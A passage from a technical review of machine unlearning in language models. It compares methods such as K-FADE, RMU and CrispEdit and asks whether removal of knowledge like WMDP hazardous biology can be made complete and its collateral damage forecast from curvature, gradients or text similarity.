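All three methods brought WMDP scores close to chance, so they differ mainly in how much else they changed. K-FADE changed replies to general instructions a little over half as much as RMU did, although the two had nearly the same MMLU scores.

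In tests on Phi-1.5, K-FAC, which accounts for interactions between weights that diagonal scores ignore, changed the retain-set predictions much less than diagonal scores did for the same level of forgetting. The diagonal version could also forget well, but the model lost much more of its general usefulness. This is the best evidence so far that including these interactions would improve a forecast of breadth.

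The removal did not last. After 200 steps of fine-tuning on harmless biology papers, nearly all of the WMDP biology score returned. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text also restored the removed knowledge in the ELM and RMU models, but less of it in the K-FADE model. Adding the original K-FADE update to the fine-tuned model suppressed much of the knowledge again. A company can use this fix while it controls the weights, but not after publishing them.

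### Writing new facts into flat directions

*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi et al., 2026) uses curvature to add facts instead of removing them. The method fits K-FAC to Wikipedia text and finds the sharpest components, which together hold a set share of the curvature (70% or 90% in the main tests). It then fine-tunes on the new facts, removing the part of every gradient that lies along those components.

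The method limits the Bregman divergence, which is the change in loss minus its first-order part. Because that part is subtracted, the original model doesn't need to be at a minimum of the loss. For a language model, this divergence is the same KL divergence that K-FADE limits.

The first test used a small image classifier, for which the researchers could compute the exact Hessian. The network learned to recognise handwritten digits and then clothing, and projecting away the Hessian's sharpest directions preserved its digit recognition well. K-FAC came reasonably close to this result, while a projection based only on activations did worse. The researchers recomputed the directions whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%, because the original ones were no longer accurate.

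They then taught 3,000 facts from ZsRE, a factual question set, to LLaMA-3-8B. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and ARC-Challenge tests it on school science questions.

| Method | New facts learned | MMLU | IFEval | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 69.5% | 69.3% | 58.0% | 73.5% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 46.8% | 69.3% | 45.0% | 43.0% | 50.0% |
| One tuned layer, no curvature | 69.5% | 69.5% | 70.1% | 54.0% | 75.5% |
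| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 69.5% | 67.9% | 55.0% | 76.0% |

CrispEdit avoided nearly all the damage that plain fine-tuning caused, and it did about as well with two other sets of facts. The ARC-Challenge score fell by 3 or 4 points each time, but with only 200 questions per task, a change of that size could be noise. Fine-tuning a single, carefully chosen layer preserved the other abilities equally well without using curvature. Curvature did help the model learn more of the new facts, especially when the prompt didn't indicate that a question was coming (57.4% compared with 25.2%).

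The curvature sample included none of these benchmarks, and as few as 100 samples gave good protection. A sample that small can't have covered school mathematics, science and instruction-following separately, so the projection more likely protects something they all depend on, such as the ability to write a coherent answer. When Ikram and colleagues asked a model fine-tuned without the projection about a singer's voice type, it repeated a garbled piece of the answer over and over.

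The CrispEdit and OLMo results appear to conflict. CrispEdit writes new facts into the flat directions of the layers it edits, and arithmetic survived, but deleting flat directions from OLMo ruined it. The simplest explanation is that adding a small change to a direction does less harm than erasing everything the model had stored there. The results may also differ because the two teams edited different models and different matrices. However, the OLMo edit damaged obscure facts most, and the CrispEdit benchmarks contain few of these, so similar harm could have gone unnoticed.

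### Inside and outside the curvature sample

Curvature measured on one kind of text can limit damage on another. The K-FADE curvature estimate did not use the Alpaca instructions, yet most replies to them changed very little. The exceptions were on topics close to the target. The edited model produced strings of brackets and fragments when asked to describe how a virus enters a host cell, compare two DNA sequences, or summarise a result about a mutant peptide. McKinney and colleagues found its largest changes in cell biology, virology and genetics. RMU failed on similar subjects, while ELM mostly failed on simple programming.

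The forecast built into the step size didn't predict this damage. If all eight steps had pointed in the same direction, the formula would have predicted a KL divergence of about 0.0004 on the retain set. The average divergence on Alpaca was about 70 times higher. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because McKinney and colleagues don't report the divergence on the retain set for this edit, and their code may scale the curvature differently. But even an accurate forecast for Wikipedia text wouldn't have identified virology as the subject most at risk.

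Including a capability in the sample doesn't guarantee its safety either. On TOFU, K-FADE took one step to remove 10% of the invented authors from Llama-2-7B, using the other authors to estimate the curvature. It scored 0.85 on forget quality (here the p-value itself, so 1 is best), compared with 0.02 for SimNPO. The table gives the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match:

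| Questions about | In the curvature sample? | Retrained without the forget set | After K-FADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other invented authors | Yes | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Real authors | No | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| World facts | No | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The sampled knowledge declined far more than the rest. Part of the drop may be a change of wording, since the retrained model had learned the exact answers. Still, similarity to the target seems to have mattered more than inclusion in the sample. The other invented authors differ from the forgotten ones only in the details, so most directions that change the model's knowledge of one group also change its knowledge of the other.

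The same could be true of virology and the rest of biology. McKinney and colleagues used WMDP's retain set of harmless biology papers in their relearning test but not to estimate curvature. Repeating the edit with those papers in the curvature sample would show whether the gibberish about cells and viruses came from a poor sample or from an overlap that no sample can fix.

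## Can the completeness of a removal be forecast?

A forecast of completeness has to predict more than the test score or forget loss right after the edit, because the knowledge may still be in the weights, as it was after K-FADE's edit of Zephyr.

### Suppression and removal

A small model illustrates the difference. Suppose it stores each yes-or-no fact in its own weight, wᵢ, and all the facts share a second weight, b. The logit of the correct answer is b × wᵢ. At first b is 1 and each wᵢ is 2.2, so every correct answer has a probability of 0.9. The table compares three edits, each followed by retraining on some of the facts. Retraining mostly changes b, because it affects every fact. The last column shows the result for a fact left out of the retraining.

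| Edit | Probability of correct answer | Loss | Probability after retraining on other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set every wᵢ to 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Set b to 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | about 0.90 |
| Set b to −1 | 0.10 | 2.30 | about 0.90 |

Only the edit to wᵢ removes any facts. The edits to b, including the one with the highest loss, suppress the facts but leave them all in place.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested for removal in a similar way. They define a fact as removed if the edited weights would be the same had the model learned a different answer. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If an edit has removed this fact, nobody can tell from the edited weights whether the model originally learned 1948 or 1949. Formally, the mutual information between the edited weights and the answer is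 zero.

Nobody can compute that quantity for a language model, so they estimated it by retraining. They edited Llama 3 8B to remove a set of facts unrelated to each other, retrained it on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. Learning some of the facts shouldn't help the model guess the others, so any accuracy it regains on those must come from information still in the weights.

The experiments tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, keeping only edits that lowered accuracy on retained knowledge by at most 5%. Three of the datasets covered facts from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and WMDP questions filtered to reduce overlap. After retraining, the edited models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Even an RMU edit strong enough to cut retained accuracy to 25% left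 the years largely recoverable, so severe damage to a model doesn't prove that the edit removed the knowledge.

The 88% figure slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing alone scores 25%. If the original model scored 70%, an edited model at 88% of that would score 62%. That is about four-fifths of the way from guessing to the original score, so the removal would still have failed.

The fourth dataset paired random names with random birth years, which the model learned in a short fine-tune before the edit. The first version gave some names more than one birth year, and retraining with that version brought the removed facts back. After Deeb and Roger fixed the error and reran the experiment, recovery was still high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31% after the same retraining, so if the original model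 knew nearly all of them, those two methods removed almost all of them.

This evidence comes from only one dataset, but it is a reason for caution about benchmarks such as TOFU, which also teach a model invented facts by fine-tuning. A forecast calibrated on them may overestimate how completely an edit will remove pretrained knowledge.

Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could detect hidden facts. They trained birthdays into the first half of a model's layers and then edited only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the weights. The edit lowered accuracy to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. Passing the test doesn't guarantee removal, since a model might pass if each fact were hidden in a different place. The test also can't be used for a skill such as programming, because practice on some tasks helps with the rest.

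Later work mostly agrees that current methods leave much of the knowledge in place. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* covers six methods and three models, and finds that changing the prompt alone can bring back much of what an edit seemed to remove. In LACUNA, some of the data still leaked after fine-tuning, even when edits were confined to the weights that had learned it.

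### Which examples are hard to remove?

The same unlearning method removes some examples but not others. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use each example's circuit to try to predict whether it will be removed. The circuit is the set of connections between model components that matter most to the model's answer. They estimate a connection's importance by multiplying a change in the activation at its start by the gradient at its end, averaged over a path between two inputs.

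Their score compares each example's circuit with an easy reference and a hard one. To find the references, they run trial edits and pick out small groups of examples that end with very high or very low loss. They repeat this with five random seeds and keep the examples chosen every time. If s_E and s_H are the circuit's similarities to the easy and hard references, the circuit-guided unlearning difficulty is

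CUD = (1 − s_E) / ((1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H))

An example with a similarity of 0.8 to the easy reference and 0.4 to the hard one scores 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest).

Cheng and colleagues then used the score to choose easier and harder forget sets from TOFU. The numbers below are 100 minus a measure of word overlap with the correct answers, so higher means more forgetting. The unedited model scored 22.0. (UNDIAL trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the tokens to be forgotten.)

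| Method | Easy set | Standard set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 50.4 | 43.4 | 33.2 |
| NPO | 57.9 | 54.0 | 35.7 |
| SimNPO | 67.3 | 65.5 | 47.9 |
| UNDIAL | 68.6 | 68.3 | 57.9 |
| Average | 61.1 | 57.8 | 43.7 |

The score is good at finding hard examples, which lowered forgetting by an average of 14.1 points, but the easy set raised it by only 3.3. This pattern holds for all four methods, and the score is almost uncorrelated with text length (−0.02). It is also fairly stable when the trial edits use a different loss (correlation 0.76). Because it requires trial edits, it takes more compute than a score computed from the original model alone.

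The larger problem is that Cheng and colleagues measured only the models' outputs right after the edit. They found that easy examples rely on a few heavily reused connections, mostly in the early and middle layers. Hard examples use more varied connections, many of them in late layers or leading directly to the output. An edit can suppress an easy example by disrupting a few shared connections, but setting b to 0 does the same thing in the small model. The examples that are easiest to suppress could therefore be among the easiest to bring back, and only a relearning test would show whether they are.

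Memorization is another candidate. *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) defines an example's memorization as

log(average probability with the forget set in training) − log(average probability without it)

If training on a passage raises its probability from 0.3 to 0.9, its memorization is 1.10, but if the model would have given it 0.85 without that training, the value is 0.06. The exact score requires models trained without the forget set, and a developer who had such a model wouldn't need the edit.

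Researchers disagree about whether memorized examples are harder or easier to forget. In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2025) use memorization scores to grade sets of images by difficulty, and treat the most memorized as the hardest to forget. In *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, Chang and Khanna (2026) argue that memorized examples are easier to forget. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with three levels of random noise in the images, assuming that more noise forces more memorization. After 450 steps of gradient ascent combined with retain training, the average forget loss was 2.50, 2.93 and 5.58, from least noise to most. The standard deviations were between 1.3 and 2.4, so only the noisiest condition stands out.

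The two views use different standards of success. One aims to match a model that never saw the examples, so an unmemorised example needs no edit, because that model would get it right too. The other aims to make the model fail, which is hard for the same example because everything else the model learned supports the right answer. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous capability needs the model to fail, so knowledge that follows from many other things the model knows should be the hardest to remove.

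Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach similarly report in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) that facts that appear more often in the pretraining data are harder to unlearn. The birthdays fit this pattern, since the model was trained on them only in a short fine-tune. Anyone with access to the training text can count how often a fact occurs, so frequency is one of the easiest predictors to measure. Frequency could even help the developer in the virology case, if the most dangerous details are rarer than the textbook material worth keeping.

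### Signs in the edited model

Some measures can help tell suppression from removal after an edit. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) edited Yi-6B, an open model with six billion weights, and then briefly retrained it. In the runs below, the model received 100 removal requests one after another. The unedited model predicted 78.9% of tokens correctly on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

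| Method | Learning rate | Forget set, after edit | Forget set, after retraining | Retain set, after edit | Retain set, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Random labels | 0.000005 | 0.1% | 80.8% | 0.4% | 65.3% |
| Random labels | 0.00003 | 0.0% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| NPO | 0.000005 | 51.0% | 82.7% | 52.3% | 65.5% |
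| NPO | 0.00003 | 37.8% | 57.0% | 37.9% | 45.6% |

The two edits with random labels initially produced nearly identical forget-set accuracies, 0.1% and 0.0%. After retraining, one model returned to normal and the other remained badly damaged.

To find how the recoverable models differed internally from the others, Xu and colleagues compared the main direction of each layer's activations before and after the edit, the overall similarity of the activations, and the empirical Fisher scores. In the recoverable models, the activations stayed close to the originals. In the others, they changed greatly across many layers, and the Fisher scores shrank and stayed small even after retraining. Xu and colleagues graph these results but give no threshold that a developer could use to classify a new edit.

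Recovery in this study is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than in Deeb and Roger's test, because retraining on the forget set can teach the model the text again. But Xu and colleagues report that retraining on retained or unrelated text restored the internal measures almost as well.

None of the irreversible edits in the table is a successful removal, because each time the model also lost much or all of its ability on the retain set. Low Fisher scores may therefore be a sign of a broken model, and these runs can't show what the scores would be after a clean removal.

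The table also shows why the original weights alone aren't enough to forecast how complete a removal will be. With the same model, method and data, raising the learning rate sixfold turned a recoverable edit into a permanent one. Any importance measure computed before the edit would have been identical for both runs.

Other researchers use curvature after the edit for related purposes. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) checks whether the edit was localised by comparing changes in Fisher and Hessian scores for the target with changes for closely related knowledge that should survive. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) addresses a different kind of failure, which occurs when the edited weights are stored with fewer bits. Its method tries to reduce the slope and curvature of the forget loss at the edited weights,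 so that rounding them changes that loss less.

A simpler measure is how far the edit moved the weights. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) studied it in image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. The main forget set contained unusual pictures of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10. Several methods lowered accuracy on these pictures to around 50%, about the same as for a model trained without them. Fine-tuning the edited models on the retain set alone, which contained none of these pictures, raised accuracy on them to nearly 100%. The model trained without the pictures stayed at about 50%, so the edited models must have kept information about them.

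Methods that moved the weights further generally resisted this recovery better. Siddiqui and colleagues tested the idea by building methods that increase the distance between the old and new weights. One adds random noise to all the weights and then fine-tunes on the retain set, and another rewards distance directly. Both were much more resistant than earlier methods. A third method, which put a region of high loss between the old and new weights without moving them as far, helped less. These experiments are better evidence than a correlation across existing methods, though the paper doesn't give a coefficient for how closely distance tracks resistance.

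The most resistant methods also had the lowest test accuracy. The strategy may be harder to use on a language model because fine-tuning on the retain set has to repair any damage from the extra movement, and no retain set covers everything the model can do.

A developer can set a target distance before the edit, so distance could be part of a forecast, but it isn't enough by itself. Chen and colleagues' NPO and RMU edits moved a language model almost equally far, yet much more of the removed text came back after RMU than after NPO.

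### Does the original model's curvature help?

A brief search found no study that used the original model's Fisher information or Hessian to forecast whether removed knowledge would return. The closest work is on forecasting how much effort the initial forgetting will take.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, add random noise to the weights and measure how much an example's log-probabilities change. If Pₜ(θ) is the log-probability of token t and δ is the noise, with variance σ² on each weight, their memory removal difficulty is

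MRD = | average over δ of Σ (Pₜ(θ) − Pₜ(θ + δ)) / Pₜ(θ) |

For very small noise, MRD is about ½σ² |Σ tr(Hₜ)/Pₜ|, where Hₜ is the Hessian of Pₜ and tr(Hₜ) is the sum of its diagonal entries. Despite the name, a low MRD means the example is hard to remove, because noise barely affects it.

Feng and colleagues computed the MRD of ten examples from TOFU and ten from WMDP, then counted the updates each removal method needed to make the model forget them. Examples with a lower MRD generally needed more updates. In a larger sample, MRDs were lower for frequent examples and for those to which the model already assigned a high probability, and higher for examples with rare words. This agrees with the finding that frequent facts are harder to remove.

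It is weak evidence for the Hessian, though. By the formula, MRD should grow in proportion to the variance of the noise, but when Feng and colleagues made the noise up to four times as strong, MRD stayed near 0.64. Their published algorithm also takes the absolute value of each trial before averaging, so the first-order effects of the noise don't cancel as the formula requires. The number they tested is probably not the Hessian term. The paper also contradicts itself about curvature. Its definition implies that sharply curved examples are easy to remove, but one passage says that high curvature makes a model less sensitive to changes and so requires more updates.

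MRD and CUD don't agree with each other either. On TOFU, Cheng and colleagues found a correlation of −0.27 between CUD and a difficulty score based on MRD. If both measured difficulty well, the correlation should be clearly positive.

Chang and Khanna's theory uses the Hessian differently, comparing the Hessians of individual examples to see whether their losses curve in the same directions. They call this property coherence. For n examples whose losses each curve in only one direction, and by the same amount, coherence is n if they all share that direction and 1 if the directions are all different. When the forget and retain examples are highly coherent, raising the loss on one set and lowering it on the other pull the weights in opposite directions, and the weights stay near the original minimum, whereas they move away from it more easily when coherence is low.

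The predicted boundary between staying and escaping closely matched simulations in which Chang and Khanna used 50 forget and 50 retain examples and constructed the Hessians themselves. The formula includes the learning rate and batch size, which is an advantage given how much the learning rate mattered for Yi-6B. But any escape counts as successful unlearning, even one in which the weights grow without limit. In a language model, that would look more like catastrophic collapse than a removal. The theory also does not predict whether the knowledge could return.

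### Why high importance is ambiguous

High importance can mean that knowledge is easy to disrupt. In the small model with 100 facts, the shared weight b has an average Fisher score of 0.43, about 480 times the 0.0009 of each wᵢ. An edit that targeted the most important weight would change b, suppressing all the facts at once without removing any of them. Merullo and colleagues' results for OLMo suggest that real networks may have a similar structure.

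High importance can also mean that a model stores a fact in many places. Suppose the logit of an answer is the sum of ten weights instead of one. Each weight has the same Fisher score as the single weight would, so the total score is ten times as high. Random noise of the same size on every weight changes the answer more, which makes the fact look fragile. But removing the fact means resetting all ten weights. If the edit can change only three of them, perhaps because the others are in different layers, it has to push those three past zero to cancel the rest. The other seven still hold their share of the fact, and retraining can easily undo the cancellation.

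Redundancy can have the opposite effect on importance if the copies act as backups. When any one of ten weights is enough to produce the answer, changing one of them makes no difference, so each looks unimportant. A fact stored this way is hard both to suppress and to remove. A developer who knows only the total importance can't tell these cases apart.

Comparing scores between facts might help. In the small model, b is important to every fact, while each wᵢ is important to only one. A ratio like the one in FILA would pick out wᵢ if the retain set included other facts that depend on b. A forecaster could test this kind of score with Deeb and Roger's design by scoring each fact before the edit and checking whether the scores predict which held-out facts return after retraining.

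## Can damage to other capabilities be forecast?

Forecasts of damage to other capabilities have been more accurate than forecasts of whether an edit fully removes its target. The best-tested method, from Su and colleagues, uses no importance measure. It predicts damage to other knowledge by comparing the text in the forget set with the text the model should retain.

### Forecasting from the text alone

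They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. For every forget set they ran separate edits of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, keeping the settings fixed. They then measured perplexity on passages from all ten topics.

With every model and method, the average damage was greatest on the forget set, smaller on the rest of its topic, and smallest on other topics. Gradient ascent raised Llama's perplexity to 5.2 times its original value on the forget set, 3.8 times on the rest of the topic, and 2.4 times on other topics. It raised Qwen's perplexity on the forget set almost 13-fold. NPO and UNDIAL raised forget-set perplexity by at most 65% in either model, so they hardly removed anything.

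Su and colleagues forecast the collateral damage ratio, which is 0 for a selective edit and 1 for an unselective one. For each pair of a forget set and an evaluation set, they calculated 80 features, such as the lengths of the texts, the variety of their words, and the distance between their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, here computed by a small separate model. They fitted three kinds of regression to the features. Ridge regression uses a weighted sum of the features, and the other two combine many decision trees.

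In the first test, they left out one of nine topics at a time and predicted the damage ratio for edits whose forget sets came from that topic. In the second, they predicted the ratio for edits from a tenth topic that they had never used in training. The table gives the range of R², the share of the variation in the damage ratio that the forecast accounts for, across the three regressions.

| Model | Method | R², nine topics left out in turn | R², tenth topic |
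|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Gradient ascent | 0.75 to 0.82 | 0.57 to 0.71 |
| Llama | NPO | 0.55 to 0.82 | 0.54 to 0.58 |
| Llama | UNDIAL | 0.76 to 0.85 | 0.61 to 0.87 |
| Qwen | Gradient ascent | 0.79 to 0.87 | 0.26 to 0.75 |
| Qwen | NPO | 0.34 to 0.53 | 0.39 to 0.69 |
| Qwen | UNDIAL | 0.62 to 0.83 | 0.86 to 0.89 |

These forecasts are good for something computed before the edit. The best regression in the first test had a typical error of 0.06 for Llama under gradient ascent. If an edit raises perplexity on the forget set fivefold and the predicted ratio for some other text is 0.5, the forecast is a 2.2-fold rise in that text's perplexity. An error of 0.06 in either direction would change the forecast to 2.0 or 2.5. The developer has to supply the fivefold figure, because the ratio describes damage only relative to forgetting.

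The choice of regression is a weak point, because the method that does best on past topics may not do best on a new one. For Qwen under gradient ascent, one of the tree methods did best on the nine topics, with an R² of 0.87, but reached only 0.50 on the tenth, where ridge regression reached 0.75.

The most predictive single feature was the distance between the average embeddings of the forget set and the evaluation set. The further apart they were, the less damage the edit did. Forget sets with longer texts, or with passages very similar to each other, tended to do more damage. Features of the evaluation set alone mattered less.

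It is harder to say how well the forecasts rank the pairs, because the paper gives two sets of rank correlations that don't agree. One set covers only Llama and gives 0.54 for gradient ascent, 0.56 for NPO and 0.59 for UNDIAL. Forecasts that use only the relation between the average embeddings get 0.43, 0.35 and 0.60 for the same three methods. The other set takes the best of the three regressions for each model and reaches 0.93 for gradient ascent and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL. Both sets describe the test that leaves out each of nine topics in turn. An R² of 0.82 implies an ordinary correlation of at least 0.9, which fits the higher figures better. The lower figures might come from ranking pairs within smaller groups, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

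Some of the accuracy may also come from learning which passages are easily damaged by any edit. In the first test, only the forget sets are on a new topic, and the regression was fitted to the damage other edits did to the same evaluation passages. Jin and Ren found that some documents are damaged more than others whatever a model learns. Su and colleagues don't report a baseline that predicts each evaluation set's damage as its average under earlier edits, which would show how much comparing the texts adds.

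The forecast also requires finished edits as training data. Each predictor was trained on 80 or 90 edits, all made with the same model, method and learning rate. Collecting that many is worthwhile for a company that handles many removal requests, but not for a developer who wants to remove virology knowledge once.

### Distance from hazardous biology

Wikipedia topics are a mild test, since nobody needs to remove them. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how damage spreads to other topics when hazardous biology knowledge is removed. They extracted 584 topics from the WMDP biology questions, retrieved up to 1,000 related Wikipedia articles for each, and used a language model to write roughly 353,000 multiple-choice questions from the articles. They then tested versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had edited with eight removal methods.

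All eight methods reduced accuracy most on subjects similar to the target, and nearly all did less damage to less similar subjects. Under ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly as similarity to the target decreased, whereas gradient difference and TAR caused steep drops even on the least similar subjects. Earlier tests of the same edited models had reported only a minimal loss on MMLU.

The curves seem to depend more on the method than on the model. ELM produced nearly the same curve in Llama, Mistral, Zephyr and Yi models, and RMU did so in the two models Rinberg and colleagues tested it on. A developer might therefore be able to measure a method's curve on one model and use it as a forecast for another. This can't work for every method, since gradient ascent raised Qwen's perplexity on the forget set more than twice as much as Llama's in the PreUnlearn experiments. The curve also changes during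 the run, so a forecast has to specify when the edit will stop. Accuracy under RMU kept falling from checkpoint to checkpoint, while under ELM it dropped early and then partly recovered.

Each point on these curves averages thousands of questions at the same distance, so a curve can't show which of two equally distant subjects will be damaged more. Distance in meaning may also fail to predict damage to skills that have no particular subject. For example, the K-FAC edit of OLMo ruined arithmetic, and ELM's removal of hazardous biology mostly harmed simple programming.

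### Changing how entangled a model is

Distance between texts may predict damage because models tend to process similar texts in similar ways. But two models can process the same texts differently, and a forecast based only on text would be the same for both. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tested how much this matters by varying the model while keeping the texts and the removal methods the same.

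Researchers trained six models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia, in which biology made up about 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units as a biology subnetwork. During the last part of training, biology articles could change only this subnetwork. A tenth of the other articles trained the model with the subnetwork switched off, and the rest trained it normally. This last part made up 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training, depending on the model.

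The researchers measured entanglement by averaging the final-layer activations for each article and comparing the resulting sets of points for biology and for other subjects. By three statistics, the sets moved apart as the share of special training grew. The biggest change came between 40% and 60%, which split the models into a more entangled group and a less entangled one.

Wybitul and colleagues then removed biology from each model with Wang and colleagues' weighted gradient ascent, Siddiqui and colleagues' method of rewarding distance from the original weights, and RMU. They compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4:

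| Method | Rise in retain loss, most entangled model ÷ least entangled models |
|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 |
| Rewarding distance | about 1.3 |
| RMU | about 4 |

Weighted gradient ascent gave the clearest result, because the two groups of models separated cleanly. For the distance method, the error bars overlap. Under RMU, the retain loss hardly rose in any model, and the model with 20% special training did about as well as the least entangled ones, although its activations were still quite entangled.

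They also tested the models on medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are close to biology but were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. Performance fell more in these subjects than in the retained ones. Less entangled models again did better under the first two methods, while the RMU results were less clear.

This is the best evidence that something inside the model, measurable before the edit, causes collateral damage, but it doesn't identify the cause. The researchers measured activations, but the special training works by separating weights, and Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that it may have changed other properties of the models. Lower overlap in the weights could explain the result just as well. Computing the Fisher overlap between biology and the other subjects in all six models, which already exist, would show whether an importance measure gives the same order.

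A developer also can't yet use the activation scores to list the subjects most at risk, because the scores' absolute values aren't comparable between pairs of subjects. A developer can use them to tell whether biology and geography are more entangled in one model than in another, but not whether medicine is more at risk than geography within the same model.

### Did low Fisher overlap mean less damage?

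A Fisher overlap depends on the weights, so it could detect differences between models that text comparisons miss. *Where Identity Lives*, by Ko and colleagues, is one of the few studies that computed the overlap and then edited the model. It measured the overlap between biographical questions about a person and visual questions about the person's photograph in each of four parts of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images and text.

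The overlap was highest in the vision encoder, which processes the image, and the projector, which passes the result to the language model. It was lower in the language model's attention layers and lowest in its feed-forward layers. The feed-forward layers also had the lowest overlap in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If overlap forecasts damage, editing the feed-forward layers should do the least harm.

One study ranked the layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by causal tracing, then used NPO to remove facts about some invented people, changing a different set of layers each time. The last column shows the points lost on other people divided by the points lost on the people to be forgotten.

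| Layers edited | Correct, people to forget | Correct, other people | Damage per point forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 83.4% | – |
| Whole language model | 60.0% | 73.5% | 0.41 |
| Feed-forward, top-ranked | 50.0% | 76.8% | 0.19 |
| Feed-forward, middle-ranked | 66.0% | 72.3% | 0.62 |
| Feed-forward, bottom-ranked | 16.0% | 17.2% | 0.97 |
| Feed-forward, random | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.99 |
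| Attention, top-ranked | 74.0% | 76.5% | 0.69 |

The best edit was in the part of the model with the lowest overlap, as the forecast implies, but so were the two worst, which destroyed nearly all of the model's knowledge about people. Low overlap across a family of layers therefore doesn't guarantee a selective edit, and the choice of layers within the family mattered far more. Ko and colleagues did not average over repeated runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a drop from 83.4% to 0.7% is too large to be noise.

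The experiment also leaves most of the forecast untested. It included no edits to the vision encoder or the projector, where the overlap predicted the most damage. And the overlap compared facts about people with visual questions, but the table reports scores on facts about other people. A proper test would compute the overlap for each set of layers, edit each set until the model had forgotten the same amount, and then check the model's answers to questions about the photographs.

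### Gradient similarity

Research on editing single facts offers a longer record of forecasts from gradients. When an editor changes a fact, related facts should change too. If Leonardo DiCaprio becomes a citizen of Syria, for example, a model should infer that he mainly speaks Arabic. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, tried to predict how well edits spread with a measure they call GradSim:

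GradSim = cos(∇P(answer 1 | question 1), ∇P(answer 2 | question 2))

GradSim is the cosine between the gradients of the two facts' probabilities in the unedited model. Researchers edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2-7B with ROME and MEMIT, a version of ROME that can change many facts at once. The correlation between GradSim and the spread of the edits reached 0.85. This may be partly because the points fall into two clusters, which the researchers think are successful and failed edits.

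GradSim also accounts for some strange errors. After the edit, the models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for this sentence and the version without "not" were very similar, so an update that raised the probability of "Syria" in one also raised it in the other. In a bilingual English-Chinese model, the gradients for the same fact in the two languages had near-zero similarity, and edits made in one language mostly did not carry over to the other.

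GradSim did not forecast collateral damage in the tests by Qin and colleagues. Two of their six tasks tested facts that should have stayed the same, and on these the paper's appendix reports no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in probability. They take this as confirmation that GradSim is specific to intended changes, but these were the only tasks that tested for collateral damage.

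Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. They applied five editing methods to GPT-J and found that, on average, its answers went from right to wrong for 64.7% of the neighbouring facts that should have been preserved. They grouped the edits by three measurements of the facts around each target. How strongly the facts move together in weight space was associated with wanted changes for most methods, but only weakly with damage. Damage rose with the similarity between the activations of the edited fact and those of the preserved facts, and rose most clearly where the preserved facts were densely packed. As Huang and colleagues point out, these are correlations across naturally occurring facts.

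There is a simple mathematical link between activations and gradients. For a single token, the gradient of a linear layer's weights is the product of the layer's input activations x and the gradient δ at its output. For two examples, the dot product of their gradients is therefore

(x₁ · x₂)(δ₁ · δ₂)

Activation similarity captures only the first factor. If x₁ and x₂ are at right angles, an update for one example can't affect the other through this layer. If they are similar, the second factor determines whether the update helps or harms the other example. Gradients therefore contain more information, but the sign of the second factor can vary from token to token and may change as the weights change. This could be why cruder measures of closeness sometimes forecast damage better.

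*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) reports more favourable results for gradients. Grokking is a sudden improvement on new examples that occurs in some models long after they have fitted their training data. In models that had reached this stage, the gradients of forget and retain examples were less similar, and removals were more selective. But the paper compares whole models at two stages of training, so it doesn't show that gradient similarity can predict which capability a given edit will damage.

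### Text against gradients

Jin and Ren made the most direct comparison of gradient-based and text-based predictors, though they studied ordinary fine-tuning rather than removal. On OLMo-1B, gradients barely predicted forgetting, and text similarity did no better. Forgetting had a correlation of −0.05 with word overlap and 0.02 with the similarity of the texts' representations.

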